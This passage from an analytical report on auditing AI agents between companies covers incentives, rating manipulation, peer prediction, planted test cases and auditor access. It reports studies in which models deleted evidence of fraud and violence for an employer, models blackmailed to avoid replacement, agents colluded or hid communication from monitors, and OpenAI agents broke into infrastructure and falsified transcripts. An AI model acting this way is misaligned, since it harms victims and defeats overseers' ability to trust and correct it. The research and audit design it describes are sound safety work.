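| **Agency reports the airline** | Agency −11, airline −11 | Agency −1, airline −10 |
| **Agency stays silent** | Agency −10, airline −1 | Agency 0, airline 0 |

Each company saves €1,000 by staying silent, whatever the other does, and both are best off if neither reports anything. They don't need to agree to stay silent or even discuss it. The customers bear the loss and have no say in either company's choice.

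A reward for reporting may not be enough to end the silence between companies that deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose other members of the federation pay €3,000 for each confirmed report. In a single round, each company gains €2,000 by reporting the other. But if the companies deal with each other every month, the first to report can expect reports in return. It gains €2,000 once and then loses €8,000 in every later month, since each company pays the penalty and collects the reward. If δ is the chance that the relationship continues for another month, silence is at least as profitable as reporting whenever δ is 0.2 or more. To make reporting more profitable, the reward has to exceed €1,000 + (€10,000 × δ). For partners with a 90% chance of continuing, it has to exceed €10,000, which is the amount of the penalty.

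Rewards of that size would also tempt companies to make false accusations. A federation could pay only for violations that anyone can confirm from signed records, as in PeerReview, but disputes about meaning often lack such proof. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies other theoretical options, including scoring agents with the help of their peers' reports and linking agents' rewards so that they compete. Competing agents have less reason to be lenient, but they may be too harsh.

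Using AI auditors does not remove the incentive for leniency. An auditing agent may forget the last dispute, but the companies remember it and can adjust their agents' instructions. A company could also make its agent more lenient by raising the threshold for a flag, which looks like a reasonable attempt to reduce false alarms.

### Ratings on a public ledger

ERC-8004 is a public standard meant to let agents that have never met decide whether to trust each other. It runs on Ethereum and similar blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single company controls. It has one registry for agents' identities, one for ratings from clients and one for independent checks of agents' work. The third registry would be the closest to mutual auditing, but *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed deployment of it on the three blockchains studied, up to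 13 May 2026, and therefore examined the other two.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
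| Reviewers who appear to be coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings once theirs are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most of the 173,473 registrations are placeholders. The ratings are also easy to manipulate, because the standard's built-in summary is a plain average of ratings that can be almost any number. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, a single new rating of (n + 1)τ − nm moves the average to any target τ. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings and an average of 99.9, but one rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. Even if ratings were limited to between 0 and 100, the typical agent would need only one extra perfect rating to reach an average of 90.

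The standard expects users to choose which reviewers to count in this average, and leaves more careful scoring of trust to outside services. But Xiong and colleagues found that the services needed to judge the reviewers themselves did not yet exist.

The only built-in protection against self-promotion is a rule that an agent's owner or authorised operator cannot rate it. The rule applies to the account address, so an owner can get around it by opening another account. Security researchers call one operator posing as many a *Sybil attack*. Xiong and colleagues looked for such attacks by tracing which account had first sent money to each reviewer, and flagged reviewers whose funding led back to the same source. Unrelated people might get their first funds from the same place, so some flagged reviewers may be genuine. But reviewers in the largest groups also worked through long lists of agents,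 giving the same scores and labels, which looks automated.

Few people had much money at stake. On Base, the median agent that had received payments had taken in about $0.70, though this was still 259 times the cost of a false rating. The study did not establish whether anyone lost money by trusting a false rating.

False identities would also undermine the peer witnesses in PeerReview, which assumes that each machine has a single identity. Suppose one operator adds 180 false members to a federation of 20 honest ones. If the system gives each machine three witnesses at random, all three will belong to that operator about 73% of the time (0.9³). An open market that any agent can join has no protection against this. A federation of companies that sign contracts with each other should be able to prevent it by admitting only known legal entities, although one corporate group might still own several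 of them.

### Agents that suppress evidence

An auditing agent may also side with the company that gives it instructions. *I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) tested this with an agent assigned to monitor employees' messages at a fictional cryptocurrency firm. The agent could send messages and delete those of employees, and it was told to protect the firm's profits and obey the chief executive.

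In the messages, an employee finds evidence of fraud and plans to tell the authorities. The chief executive invites the employee to the basement. Later the employee, trapped and bleeding, writes to a colleague for help. The chief executive then tells the agent that the employee has been dealt with "permanently" and orders it to delete the employee's messages from that day.

Rivasseau ran the scenario ten times with each of 16 models in January 2026 and classified the responses by hand. The models deleted evidence in 105 of the 160 runs. In 85 of these, they wrote about the fraud or violence and then put the company's interests ahead of it. Seven models deleted evidence every time, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Large. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2 never did. Only GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee in every run.

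These rates do not show how often deployed agents would suppress evidence. Rivasseau adjusted the story during early trials to make the evidence of violence clear without including a confession. When the chief executive openly admitted to murder, GPT-4.1 refused. The instructions also told the agent to delete messages that could expose the firm to liability, so the agent did not devise the cover-up itself. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

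The four models' refusals are also hard to interpret. When Rivasseau also asked whether the situation was a test, Claude Sonnet 4 said it was in every run and GPT-5.2 did in seven out of ten, but the question itself may have made them suspicious. The models may also have trained on similar stories, since Rivasseau based the scenario on a 2025 experiment by Anthropic.

In that earlier experiment, models could learn from a fictional company's emails that it planned to replace them with another AI or change its strategy. According to Rivasseau, they often acted against the company and the possible replacement, in some cases through blackmail. The results are evidence that a model may pursue its assigned goal by harmful means. They don't show whether AI systems are loyal to one another, or whether an auditing agent would shield another agent from a bad report, because the other AI in the story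 was a rival. The cover-up experiment doesn't show this either, because the models there protected an employer.

The cover-up scenario is closest to self-audit. A company should not let the same agent both read and delete the evidence. A message log countersigned by outside witnesses would at least reveal the deletion.

### Secret cooperation between auditor and auditee

An auditor and an auditee could also cooperate to hide a finding without any order from their owners. Ghanem and Al-Bander list this among the faults in their purchasing example. They consider it impossible by design if the two agents use different vendors' models and different tools, but they also recommend looking for any remaining hidden channels. The recommendation is more convincing than the claim of impossibility, because an auditor has to read text that the auditee wrote, which makes some communication between them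 unavoidable.

Closer monitoring may make secret cooperation harder to recognise. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an Australian government framework for agents that work across organisations, warns that agents may disguise their communication if monitoring conflicts with their goals. The framework presents this as a risk, not a measured result.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends random audits here too, because agents find it harder to keep colluding when they cannot predict when they will be checked. Investigators can also rerun an episode after changing or removing some of the communication between the agents. If an auditor clears an agency's agent when the two can exchange messages, but reports the missing price limit when it sees only the records, investigators should examine the messages. They may contain a legitimate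 explanation, an argument that persuaded the auditor, or an agreement between the two agents.

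## Who checks the auditing agent

An auditing agent can misread a record, give in to an argument or serve an owner who profits from a false verdict, so it needs checking too. If another agent checks it, the same doubts apply to that agent, and the chain of auditors never ends. Hurwicz (2007) addressed this problem in his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* The title comes from the Roman poet Juvenal, who thought guards were useless because nobody could trust them. Hurwicz replied that the chain can end and described several places where it does.

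Adding another auditor can do harm. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an analysis by Toeda of two checks in a row, where the second misses everything the first missed and sometimes rejects good work. Suppose 1,000 audit reports include 10 false ones. If a second auditor misses the same 10 and wrongly rejects 50 sound reports, 950 reports remain, and the share that are false rises from 1.00% to 1.05%.

### Where the chain can stop

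| Where it stops | Hurwicz's example | Equivalent for AI agents | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mechanical device | Spikes that slash the tyres of cars leaving by the wrong exit | A program that tests a fixed rule | Somebody wrote the right rule, and the program reads the real records |
| A trusted person | A judge whose ethics rule out corruption | A person who signs the verdict | The person is honest and has the power and time to check |
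| The people who bear the loss | Voters who remove officials for tolerating corruption | Customers or federation members who can dismiss an auditor | They find out about bad audits and can act together |
| A circle | Three guards who each watch another | Three companies that audit each other in a ring | Each check works, and the three do not all stay silent |

The argument for having companies audit one another in a circle, which seems the natural choice for a federation, assumes most of what has to be proved. Hurwicz says the circle succeeds if watching a guard is enough to make that guard truthful. In a circle of three, a company that receives a bad report does not audit the company that wrote it, so it cannot take direct revenge. But investigating still costs money, and all three companies save that money if nobody reports anything.

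Hurwicz also rejects the idea that a Nash equilibrium enforces itself, because the definition covers only the strategies the rules allow. Protocols such as FullReview, which make honest checking an equilibrium, have the same limit, since one company could still bribe another outside the protocol.

In practice, a chain of AI auditors probably has to end with people who know the right answer in at least some cases.

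### Paying an auditor to find planted violations

Rahman (2010), in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, explains how tests with known answers can keep a checker honest. Ann owns a restaurant and pays Bob to compare the till with the bills every night. If she paid him a bonus for each mismatch, he could report one without counting. If she paid a flat wage, he would have no reason to count. Ann therefore sometimes takes money from the till in secret. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none, so he has to count to be sure of his wage.

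A federation could do the same with audit records. Fines for missing planted errors, as in the earlier blockchain example, stop an auditor from clearing every record without reading it, but it could avoid the fines by flagging every record. Rahman's scheme therefore also needs records known to be innocent. Suppose an audit again costs €1, and planted violations and known innocent records each make up 2% of the total. If the auditor is perfect, its operator needs a bonus of at least €50 for each correct verdict on either kind. With an 80% detection rate and a 5% false-positive rate, both bonuses would have to be about €67.

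The bonus gives the company that runs the auditor a reason to pay for a better model and let it read whole transcripts.

Rahman lists many existing schemes of this kind. Airport security managers superimpose images of bombs on X-ray screens, police departments drop wallets of marked money near their own officers, and Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks includes images whose quality is already known. Financial auditors seem to do less to test their software. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, the UK's audit regulator found that none of the six largest firms formally monitored how automated tools affected the quality of their audits.

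Rahman also uses the idea to answer the regress. Suppose Bob finds a shortcut that Ann could never detect, whatever she did to the till. His reports must then match those he would have made by counting, so the shortcut serves Ann just as well and nobody needs to watch for it. For AI auditors, this works only if the planted cases cover everything real agents might do. An auditor can pass every test with planted spending violations and still miss a kind of fraud nobody thought to plant.

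### Measuring the auditor's error rates

Planted cases also show how often an auditor is wrong. Suppose a federation plants 200 violations and 200 innocent records, and the auditor flags 160 of the violations and 10 of the innocent records. Its detection rate is 80% and its false-positive rate 5%. For a measured rate x from n cases, the approximate 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(x(1 − x) / n).

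This gives a margin of 5.5 percentage points for the detection rate and 3.0 for the false-positive rate. The true rates are therefore probably between 74.5% and 85.5% for detection and between 2% and 8% for false positives. In the earlier example of 100,000 transcripts, that false-positive range corresponds to between 2,000 and 8,000 false alarms. Reducing the false-positive margin to one percentage point would take about 1,800 innocent records.

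Ghanem and Al-Bander want audit reports to give both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, or neither, because an auditor can detect every violation by flagging everything. As an example of good practice, they cite a test that Certisyn, the verification company, ran on its own software. The test made 2,940 evaluations across 60 cases and included 60 clean records, none of which the software flagged. The formula above gives no margin of error for a rate of zero, but the test still limits how high the true rate is likely to be. If the true rate were f, the chance of no false alarms in 60 independent records would be (1 − f)⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when f is 4.9%. A perfect score on 60 clean records therefore cannot rule out a rate that would produce 4,800 false alarms in 100,000 transcripts. The test also did not cover misconduct by AI agents.

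### When the auditor recognises the test

An auditor that recognises planted cases can score well on them while missing many real violations. Suppose it catches 40% of real violations. It recognises half of the planted cases as tests and catches all of those, and it catches 40% of the rest. Its measured detection rate will be 70% (0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 40%). If it recognised every planted case, the measured rate would be 100%. The auditor need not be trying to deceive anyone, since invented violations may be more obvious than real ones.

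Protected logs make realistic tests harder to build. If a federation copied a real booking and deleted the €200 limit, the hashes would no longer match, and an auditor that checked them would notice. Ordinary code could check the hashes and signatures separately, so that the auditing agent sees only the text. The test could instead be a real booking in which the agency's agent drops the limit on purpose, but somebody at the agency would then know about the test and could warn the auditor. Rahman's scheme has the same weakness, because it fails if the worker tells the monitor what the owner has secretly asked for.

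The auditee should not control the planted cases either. In Rahman's model, a worker who also runs the scheme has a reason to ignore his own secret instructions, because the monitor then gives the wrong answer and he doesn't have to pay the monitor. A third party should therefore choose the cases and hold the answers.

### Rewarding auditors that agree

Planted cases take work to create, and nobody knows the right verdict on most real records. *Peer prediction* is meant to reward honest reports without known answers. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) traces the idea to Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, who published it in 2005 as *Eliciting Informative Feedback*. Their method pays a reviewer according to how well the reviewer's report predicts the report of a randomly chosen peer. If the reviewers have the same beliefs about how their observations are related, honest reporting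 is a Nash equilibrium.

*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes language-model tools for economic theory, identifies two conditions behind this result. The score has to depend on what the reviewer saw, and the reviewers must not settle on another equilibrium with an equal or higher payoff. One of the methods it tested produced a peer-prediction scheme for honest grading, which the method's own internal reviewer rejected. The scheme could not reward honesty because it compared each grader with a figure independent of what that grader had seen.

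Dasgupta and Ghosh published an improved rule in 2013, and *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) explains and extends it. A reviewer gains a point for agreeing with a peer on the same case. The reviewer loses a point if their verdict on a second case matches the peer's verdict on a third, because that agreement can only be due to chance.

The numbers in one of Shnayder and colleagues' examples could describe two auditors who review disputed bookings:

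| | Auditor B sees no violation | Auditor B sees a violation |
|---|---|---|
| **Auditor A sees no violation** | 40% | 15% |
| **Auditor A sees a violation** | 15% | 30% |

If both report honestly, they agree on 70% of bookings. Each sees a violation in 45% of bookings, so they would agree by chance 0.55² + 0.45², or 50.5%, of the time. The average score is the difference, 0.195. Other strategies give these results:

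| What the auditors do | Agreement on the same case | Agreement by chance | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report honestly | 70% | 50.5% | 0.195 |
| Both clear everything | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| One reports the opposite of what it sees | 30% | 49.5% | −0.195 |
| Both report the opposite of what they see | 70% | 50.5% | 0.195 |
| Both are honest copies that always see the same thing | 100% | 50.5% | 0.495 |
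| Both flag bookings with odd reference numbers | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |

The rule gives nothing to an auditor that clears everything, and it punishes one that lies alone, but not two that tell the same lie. Two auditors earn as much by both reversing every verdict as by both telling the truth, and more than twice as much by ignoring the records and basing their verdicts on the reference numbers.

Shared errors are just as damaging and can occur without dishonesty. Two copies of one model score 0.495 even if they misread "I'd rather not go past two hundred" the same way every time. An auditor that read the sentence correctly would disagree with them and lose points. A federation that paid by this rule would therefore encourage its members to use the same model, when it needs them to use different ones.

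Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that this problem affects every scheme that compares reports only with each other and uses no advance knowledge of how the reviewers' observations are distributed. For every such scheme, there are situations in which all the reviewers would do better by coordinating on an irrelevant signal that takes little effort to observe than by doing the work.

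Gao and colleagues propose having a trusted reviewer check some verdicts and paying a fixed amount for the rest. An auditor then has a reason to be honest whatever its peers do. The share of verdicts that the reviewer must check is the cost of reading a record properly, divided by how much more a careful reader earns than a guesser when someone checks. If reading costs €1 and the difference is €20, the reviewer has to check 5% of verdicts. They prove that using peer prediction for the other 95% would not reduce the need for checks under any scheme of this type they knew of. Peer prediction rewards auditors for staying with the group, so it takes more checks to draw them away from a shared shortcut.

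A scheme by de Alfaro and colleagues ends the chain of auditors with trusted reviewers, who check the top layer of a hierarchy. Each layer below earns its reward by agreeing with the layer above. If the rewards at the top are strong enough, honesty is the only equilibrium. But the reviewers must be able to recognise a violation, and people did little better than chance on the carefully hidden sabotage that Shenoy and colleagues tested. Testing an auditor with a planted case avoids this problem because whoever planted it knows the answer.

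Peer prediction also assumes that a reviewer cares about a report only because of the payment for it, which limits its use between companies that audit each other. Shnayder and colleagues specifically exclude the case of a reviewer who misrates a restaurant to bring it more business. An airline that audits its own ticket seller has the same kind of interest in what its report says.

### Peer prediction with language models

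Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer prediction both to evaluate language models and to train them. A separate, often much smaller model, the "expert", estimates how likely participant B's answer is, first without seeing participant A's answer and then with it. A's score is

ln(probability with A's answer / probability without it).

If A's answer raises the expert's estimate from 20% to 50%, A scores 0.92. If it lowers the estimate to 10%, A scores −0.69.

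Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. It also worked better than training on the direct judgements of a 7-billion-parameter model. Models used as direct judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times the expert's size.

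How well the method worked depended heavily on the subject. The correlation between average score and the models' accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. A dispute over what a customer meant is probably closer to the humanities than to mathematics.

Qiu and colleagues' proofs cover only a participant who deceives alone. In tests with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least half the participants were deceptive. With a smaller expert, honest answers still scored higher when half were deceptive, but results were mixed when three of the four were. The participants were copies of one model with different instructions, and nobody told them to coordinate their lies. In a federation where most auditors run on the same model, shared honest mistakes could likewise score higher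 than correct answers.

### Choosing, paying and replacing auditors

Many published plans for AI audits do not specify who the auditor should be. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of AI systems, found no explicit auditor role in over half of the documents it covered. Most of the audits had no external, independent auditor. Over 66% were concepts or proposals, so the gap may exist partly because the field is young.

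Random assignment stops an auditee from choosing a lenient auditor. It also makes it harder for two companies to agree to stay silent about each other's problems. In a federation of 20, a company that has just received a bad report has only a 1-in-19 chance of being assigned to audit the company that wrote it next time. But random assignment does not prevent shared errors if every auditor in the pool runs on the auditee's model, so the federation would have to restrict the pool first.

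**Rotation** has the weakest evidence. Gujarat's old rules required it, yet false reports were still common. Replacing one company's auditing agent with another's also changes little if both use the same model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for audits of leading AI companies, recommends related safeguards, including a waiting period for staff who move between an auditor and a company it audits, public registers of conflicts of interest, and limits on the other services that auditors sell. It warns that excluding every expert with ties to the industry could leave too few qualified auditors.

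An auditor **paid by a third party** no longer risks its fee by reporting a violation. But a flat fee has the same flaw as Bob's flat wage, because the auditor earns it even if it inspects nothing. The Gujarat reform combined central payment with random assignment, repeat measurements and pay for accuracy, and Duflo and colleagues tested these changes only together.

**A named human signatory** puts a legally accountable person at the end of the chain of audits. Unlike an agent, that person can lose a job or a licence. Ghanem and Al-Bander let AI systems gather evidence and suggest explanations, but a named person must issue the verdict and have the authority to withhold it. They say that audit regulators in the UK and the US expect the same when firms use generative AI. However, the signatory may not have time to read the records. METR's investigators put their names to a report for which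 they had to take much of the AI analysis on trust. A signatory should at least see the auditing agent's results on planted cases and the passages that support each finding.

For a federation, the best starting point is probably the Gujarat package with a human signatory and planted cases instead of repeat measurements. Even then, the auditee may influence what the auditor sees. On Strange Loop Canon, Krishnan argues that independence is a property of the system around a model, including who summarises the information and which facts stand out. A randomly assigned, centrally paid auditor could still reach the auditee's preferred verdict if it read only the auditee's summary.

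### Grading an audit on three axes

Ghanem and Al-Bander turn these concerns into three grades, each from 0 to 3. P, for principal, reflects who controls the auditor. S, for substrate, reflects how much the auditor shares with the auditee, including model family, training data, tools, safeguards and hosting. E is the evidence grade described earlier.

| Grade | P: who controls the auditor | S: what it shares with the auditee | E: what the evidence is |
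|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The auditee | The same model, tools, safeguards and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same reporting line | A different model version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | An outside firm that the auditee pays | At most a cloud service | Signed records in a witnessed log |
| 3 | A party that someone else appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No AI component, and a separate route to the data | Records from attested code |

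The audit's overall grade is its lowest grade, because someone seeking an undeserved good verdict needs to defeat only one protection. An auditor appointed by a regulator gets a 3 for P, but if it runs the auditee's model and reads only the audited agent's own account, the overall grade is 0. If either side will not disclose its components, S cannot exceed 1.

The protocol has seven steps:

1. List each agent's tools, permissions and chain of delegation.
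2. Establish who deploys, pays, hosts and can instruct each party, which gives P.
3. Compare the models, tools and safeguards that were actually running, which gives S.
4. Grade every record that the verdict depends on and note what it covers. The lowest of these grades is E.
5. Test the auditee with simulated attacks, run from a different substrate.
6. Have a named person issue or withhold the verdict.
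7. Publish all three grades, the share of important records with a declared scope, and the auditor's error rates if anyone has measured them.

The first four steps also apply to the auditor when it is an agent. For example, an agent that checks invoices drafted by its own model family gets a 0 for S. The auditing agent's logs also need the same protection as the auditee's.

### The procurement example

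Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the grades to an imaginary agent that compares purchase orders, invoices and delivery receipts, and flags any that do not match. They consider four faults:

- A supplier's note contains instructions that make the agent suppress a warning.
- A supplier sends the same invoice twice with different payment details.
- An employee edits the agent's log afterwards.
- The agent and its auditor secretly cooperate to hide a finding.

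The table shows the chance that an audit would detect and report each fault, given that the agent itself had missed it. The figures come from a model whose main inputs Ghanem and Al-Bander chose, not from measurements of real audits.

| Audit | P, S, E | Grade | Supplier's note | Duplicate invoice | Edited log | Secret cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reports on itself | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
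| Internal team, same model family, provider's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0% | 0% |
| External firm, same model family, witnessed log | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 8.9% | 8.9% | 90.0% | 8.9% |
| Regulator's auditor, different substrate, provider's logs | 3, 3, 1 | 1 | 85.9% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Internal team, different substrate, attested records | 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 51.6% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 51.6% |
| Proposed minimum for high-risk systems | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 45.8% | 45.8% | 90.0% | 45.8% |
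| External firm, different substrate, attested records | 2, 3, 3 | 2 | 77.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 77.3% |

An attacker would choose the fault the audit is least likely to catch, so the lowest figure in each row matters most. The internal audit with the same model family catches 5.9% of faults in the two classes it can detect and none in the other two. The external firm with a different substrate and attested records catches at least 77.3% in every class.

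Each figure is the chance that the auditor notices the fault, multiplied by the chance that the auditor's owner reports it. The figure is zero if the records could not reveal the fault. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume a 90% share of common misses for a same-family auditor, which leaves it a 9.9% chance of noticing what the auditee missed. They also assume that an internal team reports 60% of what it finds, so its figure is 0.6 × 9.9%, or 5.9%. For the external firm, 0.9 × 85.9% gives 77.3%.

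Other plausible inputs change the results a lot. The 5.9% figure ranges from 2.0% to 15.7% when the share of common misses varies between 80% and 95% and the reporting rate between 40% and 80%. The 77.3% figure assumes that combining different vendors' models with a fixed-rule checker removes most shared errors, even for faults the rules don't cover. Without that assumption, it falls to 45.8%. The external audit still performs much better in all these variations, but none of the percentages is a reliable prediction of a particular company's results.

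The model also leaves out false alarms, so more auditing always looks better. It leaves out anything the human team finds for itself too, which probably makes the internal audit look worse than it would be.

### Where the lowest grade misleads

Ghanem and Al-Bander found several cases in which their own rule ranks audits in the wrong order. The internal team with a different substrate and attested records scores 1 and the high-risk minimum scores 2, but the internal team's worst result is better, at 51.6% against 45.8%. The regulator's auditor also scores 1 but misses every fault of two kinds, while the external firm with the auditee's model scores 0 and has some chance of catching all four kinds. Their proposed minimum for safety-critical systems, graded 3, 2 and 3, has a worst result of 50.9%. An audit graded 2, 3 and 2 would fail that standard, although its worst result is 77.3%.

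The rule fails in these cases because a 2 on one scale is not worth the same as a 2 on another. In the model, a strong grade for substrate can outweigh a weak one for control. Splitting one level of a scale in two would also change some audits' overall grades, even though the audits themselves were the same.

Such reversals are fairly rare. Ghanem and Al-Bander compared all 1,158 pairs of possible audits with different overall grades. The audit with the higher grade had the better worst-case result in 70.5% of pairs, the same result in 24.2% and a worse one in 5.4%. Averaging the three grades would be more misleading than taking the lowest. The average overstated the audit's strength in 92.2% of combinations, the lowest grade in 26.6% and the product of the grades in 15.6%, though the product understated it more. They keep the lowest grade partly because it is easy to read, and require audits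 to publish all three grades beside it, which a company should look at when choosing an auditor.

The top evidence grade adds nothing in the example because a witnessed log is enough for all four faults. If the provider could also invent records before committing them to the log, every audit with an E of 2 or less, including the high-risk minimum, would have a worst result of zero. So whether that minimum protects anyone depends on which attacks a company expects.

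The grades also need an independent assessor. Certisyn gave its own system a 2 for both control and evidence, but its author acknowledged that a company's grade for itself is a claim with a P of 0.

Measuring the assumed inputs would require planted cases. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose inserting their four faults, along with invented records, into test agents and having auditors at each substrate grade look for them. The tests would include panels of at least three auditors from the same model family, to look for a level below which shared misses do not fall.

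## What gives an outside auditor access to the records

Even an accurate auditor can't use intact records if the company that holds them refuses to share them. A company that agrees to an audit can still limit it by choosing what the auditor sees or by editing the report. In the flight case, the agency could show the auditor the part of its system that sends requests to airlines but withhold the part that received the €200 limit. Every hash in the records it shared would match, but the auditor would never see G1.

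Who picks the sample also matters. Suppose the agency dropped a price limit in 10 of 1,000 bookings and gives an auditor the records of 100. If the auditor picks the 100 at random, the sample has about a 65% chance of including at least one of the faulty bookings. If the agency picks them, the chance can be zero.

The best-documented cases of outside access involve companies that develop AI models. In each case, the auditor got access because the company agreed to give it.

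### Testing a model without seeing its records

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests on each other's models. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o3, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company ran its own tests through the other's API, and each relaxed some safeguards that would have interfered with the testing. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy.

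This was an unusual case of rivals examining each other's AI, but neither company opened its logs. Such tests put a model in invented situations, so they could show that an agent tends to drop price limits, but not whether it dropped one from a particular booking.

The access was also easy to withdraw. A few weeks before the results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude over an alleged breach of its terms of service, though it said it would still allow safety testing.

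### Who decides what the auditor may ask

The METR and Redwood investigators got records that included more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but OpenAI set the scope of the investigation. According to METR, they could examine events between June 26 and July 13, 2026, and answer seven specific questions. The scope left out earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, OpenAI's internal investigation and its planned fixes.

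OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They also changed the structure, emphasis and tone in places after feedback from OpenAI. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted in the report.

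OpenAI gave the investigators more access as their work went on. It had planned a two-day visit. After the investigators raised questions in their first report about how OpenAI had assembled the data, OpenAI invited them back for two more days. They noted gaps in the transcripts in their second report, and OpenAI invited them back again and gave them a fuller set.

Critics thought the scope far too narrow, particularly because it left out the break-in to OpenAI's infrastructure and the question of whether the agents' behaviour was part of a wider pattern. Some said nobody should call the report independent, since OpenAI could edit it and could choose not to invite the investigators back. They wanted something closer to an air-crash investigation, which does not need the airline's permission.

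The investigators concede that they knew a report like theirs might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. But they stand by their substantive conclusions and consider the investigation a strong precedent. METR took no payment, though it accepted the computing credits.

The critics seem right that the investigators had an incentive to soften their report. The investigators were already thinking about being invited back, so OpenAI did not need to threaten anyone. An airline that hoped to audit the same agency again would have a similar incentive. The findings still deserve some weight, because the report describes OpenAI's agents attacking another company and falsifying their own transcripts, and a company is unlikely to publish that to make itself look good.

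### Who edits the report

The public may not see the confidential evidence that an auditor sees. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) gives METR's opinion of Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. The reviewers read only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after its comments.

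The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk. However, examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The reviewers were also limited to what Anthropic had chosen to write down, like an auditor who reads the agency's account of a booking without seeing the log.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) shows that the two versions also differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The public report said that the research was significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied a factor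 of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR also listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

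This right to describe the redactions is valuable because it lets readers know how much is missing, but they still have to take the verdict on trust. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgements. Cotra, who was one of METR's investigators at OpenAI, also thinks it is premature to talk of "auditing" AI companies. The companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control.

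Many commercial disputes would be easier in this respect. "The agency passed on the €200 limit" is a specific claim that can be checked against a few records. The agency might want to keep its fares and commissions from the public, but it could do so without hiding the limit.

### Dependence without payment

Jurkovic and colleagues did their review without the wider access that Anthropic began to give METR in October 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's, and said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings. Kanehiro Akinai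 (2026) reported in the Japanese outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun that Anthropic no longer has a veto over publication of the team's risk analysis.

Gyges (2026) had argued a month earlier, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that such a team could not hold the company to account because METR was too small and too close to Anthropic, and Anthropic could revoke any authority it granted. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if the rules for financial auditors applied.

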